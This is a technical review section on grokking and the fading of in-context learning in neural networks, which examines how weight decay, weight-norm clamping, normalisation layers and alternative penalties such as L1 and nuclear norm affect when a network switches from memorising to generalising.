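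Slingshots probably don't cause ICL to fade. Liu and colleagues observed them when most training examples had collapsed at once. When they trained an image classifier on small batches, about half the examples still collapsed but no spikes appeared, because the other half kept supplying gradients. The ICL experiments also use small batches, and their sequences are almost always new.

Rounding can also slow logit growth. In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (pieces of text) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Calculating the loss in float64 raised the average logit after 100,000 steps from 183 to 498. Liu and colleagues think that the uneven frequencies of words drive this growth and that low precision partly held it back. So whether rounding speeds up logit growth when decay is removed depends on the task.

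### From fixed features to learned features

A network can also change its solution late because it learns its features slowly. It first fits the data by combining the features it had at the start, which hardly change (the *lazy* regime), and later changes the features themselves (the *feature-learning* or *rich* regime). On this view, grokking is the delayed move from the first regime to the second.

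Grokking does not require weight decay. Kumar and colleagues observed it in shallow networks trained with squared error and no regularisation, and Prieto and colleagues describe and partly repeat that work. Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay before generalisation by multiplying the network's output by a constant, k. If the output is k·h(θ), changing it by 1 requires a change of only 1/k in h. At k = 100, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change and generalisation comes later.

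Scaling up a network's output has a similar effect to starting with large weights, but it leaves the weight norm unchanged. Large starting weights may therefore delay grokking because they make the output more sensitive, not because of the norm itself.

The explanation has limits. When Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with deeper networks or with cross-entropy, no value of the multiplier produced grokking without weight decay. They argue that squared error avoids softmax collapse because it penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. In a run on MNIST with starting weights 100 times the normal size, softmax collapse affected nearly all the training examples. With decay, the norm and the share of collapsed examples both fell, and generalisation resumed.

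The terms "lazy" and "rich" describe what changes in the network, so they do not by themselves offer an alternative cause to norm pressure. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, weight decay ends the lazy phase by shrinking the weights. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, a higher effective learning rate ended it while the norm stayed constant, and the rates that produced grokking also changed the features more.

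Gning and Dohmatob compare the lazy and rich regimes to the fast and slow phases of their model, but do not claim they are the same. The memorising weights in that model settle within a time of order 1. The general solution takes a time of order 1/(εq), which is about 1,000 with the earlier values of feature strength ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1.

In their model, test accuracy can also stay low for a while after the general solution has almost fully formed, even though weight decay is zero throughout. This can happen with 395 noise features and 400 examples, because the memorising weights then adjust slowly.

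## Fixing the norm directly or penalising something else

Removing weight decay also lets the weights and logits grow, so a removal test alone cannot show whether a small norm matters. Researchers can instead fix the norm directly by rescaling the weights after every training step, which is called a *norm clamp*. They can also penalise something other than the L2 norm. In grokking experiments, networks can generalise at many different norms, though they do so later when the norm is higher. Some penalties other than L2 also produce grokking.

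### Holding the norm at a chosen level

The most detailed clamp experiment comes from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. They counted a network as having generalised when its test accuracy reached 90%.

In initial measurements, unclamped networks generalised at a norm of about 55, which varied by only 1–2% when the training share ranged from 30% to 65% of the table. In runs at λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalise sevenfold, but the norm at that point stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The norm at generalisation fell as weight decay increased, however, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3, so any threshold that the norm has to reach would depend on weight decay.

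To test whether the threshold was real, they let each network memorise and then rescaled its weights after every step. This kept the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of its usual value at generalisation. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights, training examples and training history until the rescaling began. Each setting used 16 seeds and up to 30,000 steps. The table gives median times for the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

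| ρ | Norm | Steps to generalise, learning rate 0.001 | Steps to generalise, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every level, so the norm does not have to fall to 55. At ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, no network generalised before step 20,000. The delay would have looked permanent in runs limited to 20,000 steps, and an earlier report by the same researchers interpreted it that way.

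The clamp also cancels almost all the effect of weight decay. If u is Adam's update before multiplication by the learning rate, an AdamW step produces the weights

(1 − αλ)θ − αu

Rescaling these to a fixed norm gives the same result as rescaling

θ − (α/(1 − αλ))u

Decay therefore only makes the update slightly larger, by 0.1% at α = 0.001 and λ = 1. Even so, networks clamped at ρ = 1 generalised about as quickly as unclamped ones. Once a network has memorised, it can generalise without effective decay or a falling norm, as long as something else keeps the norm low enough.

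This is good evidence that the change of solution doesn't require decay. It supports the weaker claim that decay, by controlling the norm, affects how fast the solution changes. However, the experiment measured only test accuracy, so it shows when the general solution took over but not whether the memorising circuit disappeared.

Fixing the total norm leaves some norm pressure. The network can lower its loss by shifting weight to the circuit that produces more output for the same norm, so circuit efficiency could still determine which solution it ends up using.

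### The delay law

Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the time to generalise, T, grew exponentially with the relative norm:

T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the time. From 0.85 to 1.15, the formula gives a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.3), or about 9.5, and the measured factor at the lowest learning rate was 9.0. The paper's headline figure of 19 covers a wider range, from 0.85 to 1.30, where the formula would give 29, so the growth slows near the top of the range.

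Runs with a limit of 160,000 steps confirmed the slowdown. At ρ = 1.30, the time was about 71% of what the exponential predicts for addition modulo 59 and 39% for addition modulo 41. A finer sweep modulo 59 suggests that the exponential holds up to about ρ = 1.25.

The exponent of 7.5 is an average over four table sizes. When each size is fitted separately, the exponent falls from 7.92 to 7.07 as the modulus rises from 41 to 71. Truong and colleagues treat the differences as noise because the confidence intervals overlap, but four sizes are too few to rule out a real decline. The relative norm also may not be the right quantity, since the absolute norm fits the data almost as well.

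A norm can also be too low. With a modulus of 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 memorised the training examples, but their test accuracy rose so slowly that they did not generalise within the limit. The general solution may need a minimum norm to work properly.

The effective learning rate cannot explain the delay. A network at ρ = 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.002 takes steps about 30% larger, relative to its weights, than one at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001. But the first network took 23,168 steps to generalise, compared with 1,492 for the second.

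The study does not derive the exponent from theory. Softmax collapse could cause some of the delay at high norms, since larger weights allow larger logits. Repeating the experiment in float64 would test this.

### Clamping compared with weaker or stronger decay

A low clamp might act like strong weight decay. To check, Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decay λ between 1 and 8 and plotted the time each took to generalise against its norm when it did. The networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve, so the clamp gave no speed-up beyond that from stronger decay.

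They argue that the delays at high norms are different, because no weight decay setting lets a network generalise at norms of 63 to 71. Their own measurements contradict this at the lower end of that range, where unclamped networks at λ = 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as in the runs clamped at ρ = 1.15. The comparison missed this because it included only weight decay coefficients of 1 and above. Weak decay may therefore produce much the same slow generalisation at a high norm as the clamp does.

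This matters for the results on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among a few chosen input bits is odd or even. Some of the modular addition results carried over to this task. Changing the learning rate fourfold changed the time to generalise about fourfold but changed the norm at generalisation by only 3%. Weight decay again determined that norm.

On sparse parity, unlike on modular addition, the norm at generalisation changed with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm high also had the same effect as weakening the decay. The paper treats this as a second difference between the tasks, and suggests that sparse parity has general solutions at many norms while modular addition has essentially one. But if weak decay also reproduces the clamp's effect in modular addition, the two tasks differ less than the paper claims. The results on both tasks support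 the claim that decay sets the speed.

### Rescaling the weights once

Changing the norm at a single step has little effect on the time to generalise. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to ρ values from 0.70 to 1.30, then let training continue normally, the median time stayed within about 15% of its usual value. Starting from unusually small weights did not speed up generalisation either. In both cases, the optimizer brought the norm back to its usual path. Holding the norm fixed at ρ values from 0.90 to 1.15, a narrower range, changed the time 7.3-fold.

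Truong and colleagues also ran a similar test in transformers in their first-passage study. They multiplied all the weights by 0.9 when training accuracy reached 99%, which cut the squared norm by 19%. The delay rose by a median of 80 steps, with a confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer.

By their own formula for the delay, the cut should have saved about

log(1/0.81)/(2 × 0.24 × 0.001 × 1) ≈ 440 steps

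where 0.24 is the correction they measured for AdamW. This is just outside the interval, although three seeds are too few to reject the formula. Their explanation is that rescaling does not turn the weights, which their theory also requires.

Rescaling the features once also had little effect in image classifiers. Truong and colleagues describe Rupa's study of these classifiers at the stage when the features of each class begin to cluster together. Rupa multiplied the size of the features by 0.3 or 3 and let training continue. The features returned to their usual size, and the timing of the clustering hardly changed.

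A sudden drop in the norm therefore does not trigger the change of solution. The one-off tests do not show whether the norm matters over longer periods, because the optimizer soon reverses the change in norm.

### Freezing the norm at memorisation

In the first-passage study, Truong and colleagues also froze the norm at the value it had when training accuracy reached 99%. None of the three frozen networks generalised within 30,000 steps, while the three unfrozen ones took roughly 2,000 to 4,000. The frozen networks' weights turned only about 13 degrees from their direction at memorisation, much less than weights normally turn when a network generalises. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm has to shrink for grokking to occur.

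The clamp experiments suggest a different explanation, since clamped networks generalised at a constant norm. The freeze held the norm at about 109, roughly 2.2 times the 48 to 50 at which the unfrozen networks generalised. The clamp experiments went only as far as 1.3 times the usual norm. Even if the time to generalise kept growing at the slower rate seen between ρ = 1.15 and ρ = 1.30, networks at 2.2 times the usual norm would take about 350 times as long, so the frozen networks would need around a million steps.

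This estimate extrapolates the law far beyond the tested range and to a different architecture, but it shows that 30,000 steps may be much too short. Truong and colleagues also say they cannot rule out a norm above which networks never generalise. The freeze therefore supports the claim that a high norm slows the change but does not establish that the norm has to fall.

The same problem affects the runs in which decay stopped at memorisation. Their norm started at the same high level and then grew, so their delay may have been even longer.

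### The effect of normalisation layers

The delay law also held in a one-layer attention model without normalisation, but the exponent doubled to about 15. The median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, a factor of 103. Above ρ = 1.15 the growth slowed again, and at ρ = 1.20 the time was 36% below the exponential prediction.

LayerNorm, a normalisation layer common in transformers, weakened the link between norm and timing. Truong and colleagues found that with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15–17% across training shares. The norm of the output layer, which comes after the last normalisation, varied by only 3–5%. This makes sense because the scale of the output layer's weights still affects the logits.

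The researchers then clamped one group of weights at a time. Holding the output layer's norm above its usual level delayed generalisation by up to a factor of two, and clamping an earlier group had a similar effect. No single norm controlled the timing the way the total norm did in the networks without normalisation.

This makes the freeze result harder to explain, because the transformers in the first-passage study also had LayerNorm. The freeze covered all the weights and held them at a much higher level, which might account for its stronger effect. It also made Adam's steps smaller relative to the weights. Clamping the total norm of those transformers at several levels would show whether they follow the delay law.

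Truong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Verma reset the attention heads in some transformers with LayerNorm and clipped the weight norm in matched controls, scaling the weights down when their norm exceeded a limit. Resetting the heads changed how much they differed from one another after grokking, but clipping the norm did not.

They attribute the null result to LayerNorm, which is plausible. But the experiment measured the difference between heads, not the time to generalise or whether the memorised solution survived, so it neither supports nor refutes any of the three claims about fading.

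Normalisation can also remove the delay. In their norm-separation study, Truong and colleagues describe a transformer by Yıldırım that fixes the size of the signals between layers and of the output weights, as well as the scale of the logits. On addition modulo 113, it generalised about 22 times sooner than an ordinary transformer at a learning rate of 0.0001. Without weight decay, it generalised immediately, with no memorising phase.

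This is strong evidence that fast generalisation on modular addition does not require weight decay. It is weaker evidence about the weight norm, because fixing the scale of the logits also prevents softmax collapse. The design did not speed up generalisation when the task was combining permutations of five items, so it may work partly because it suits the circular structure of modular addition.

### Penalties other than L2

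An L2 penalty is only one way to favour small weights. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights and favours solutions where many weights are zero. A nuclear-norm penalty sums a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. It favours low-rank matrices, which use only a few independent directions.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network without attention on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using each of the three penalties. All three produced grokking, with longer delays under weaker penalties. In the runs where they varied the learning rate, a higher rate shortened the delay. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose after memorisation while the network generalised.

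A model with two weights shows how the L2 norm can rise. Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁, and that the model a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ sees a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and answer 2. Any weights with 2a₁ + a₂ = 2 fit the example:

| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | Matches the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 | No |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

An L2 penalty favours the solution (0.8, 0.4), while an L1 penalty favours (1, 0). If the model first finds (0.8, 0.4) and an L1 penalty then moves it to (1, 0), its L2 norm rises as it learns the true rule.

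Notsawo and colleagues prove a general result for gradient descent with a small penalty of strength β. Under conditions on the loss near the starting weights, the network first fits the data while staying close to those weights. The penalty then pulls it towards solutions with a low penalty. The number of extra steps this takes is about

D²/(αβδ)

where D is the distance from the weights at memorisation to the nearest minimum of the penalised loss, and δ sets how close the penalty must come to its lowest possible value. Halving either the learning rate or the penalty strength doubles the time.

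The theorem establishes only that the penalty becomes small, not that the network will generalise. A small penalty helps if solutions with a small penalty follow the true rule. The theorem also covers only positive values of β, so it does not apply when the penalty is removed completely.

In some simple models, the choice of penalty determines whether the network generalises at all. When a model with one layer of weights was trained to recover a linear rule that uses only a few of its inputs, L1 penalties led to delayed generalisation. L2 penalties alone could cause a sudden late change in test error, but the model did not learn the rule, whatever the size of its starting weights. This supports the strongest claim, that the change to generalising requires a penalty, and specifically an L1 penalty in this model.

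Deeper linear networks could learn such rules without an explicit penalty, because gradient descent on several layers already has an implicit bias towards sparse solutions. Notsawo and colleagues report that adding depth can be enough to produce grokking. This appears to be an example of grokking in regression without weight decay, which Boursier and colleagues had not found.

In the modular addition experiments, weakening any of the three kinds of penalty delays generalisation. The results show that grokking does not always lower the L2 norm, but networks may still abandon memorisation because training favours solutions that are small by some other measure. These experiments can test that idea because the experimenters chose the measure before training, when they chose the penalty.

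As in the runs without decay, a rising L2 norm does not by itself rule out circuit efficiency as an explanation. With an L1 penalty, however, L2 efficiency is no longer the obvious basis for predicting which solution the network will end up using, because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

### Sparse subnetworks with the same norm

Another way to separate the norm from other properties is to compare networks with the same norm but different structures. Truong and colleagues cite *Grokking Tickets* by Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, who found that a sparse subnetwork, which keeps only some of a network's connections, generalised faster than a dense network with the same weight norm.

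This shows that the L2 norm alone does not determine the time to generalise. It is consistent with the clamp results, which show that changing the norm of a given network changes the time, because structure and norm can both matter. If the subnetwork came from a network that had already generalised, the choice of connections might also have given it part of the solution.

A difference in L1 norm could also explain the result. Four weights of 1 and one weight of 2 both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. At equal L2 norm, a sparse network usually has the smaller L1 norm, so matching only the L2 norm leaves other measures of size unmatched. The comparison did not vary weight decay, so it does not distinguish between the three claims about decay.

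### Clamping the norm during in-context learning

The clamp experiments used tasks that show grokking, so their delay law may not apply to in-context learning (ICL). A comparable test would train a network until ICL peaks and then hold the norm at several multiples of its value at the peak. If ICL faded at the same time at every norm, the total norm would not control its fading. In a network with normalisation layers, the experimenter should also clamp the output layer separately.

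If the timing did change, something other than norm pressure could be the cause. In the earlier example of uneven match strengths, stored associations had a cross-entropy about 0.047 lower than copying. If larger weights doubled all the match strengths, that gap would shrink to about 0.009. ICL might then last longer at a higher norm because replacing it would reduce the loss by less.

Using exact matches between the query and the context would remove this difference in loss. If ICL then faded when the norm was low but persisted when it was high, that would be much better evidence that the other solution replaces ICL because it produces the same output with smaller weights.
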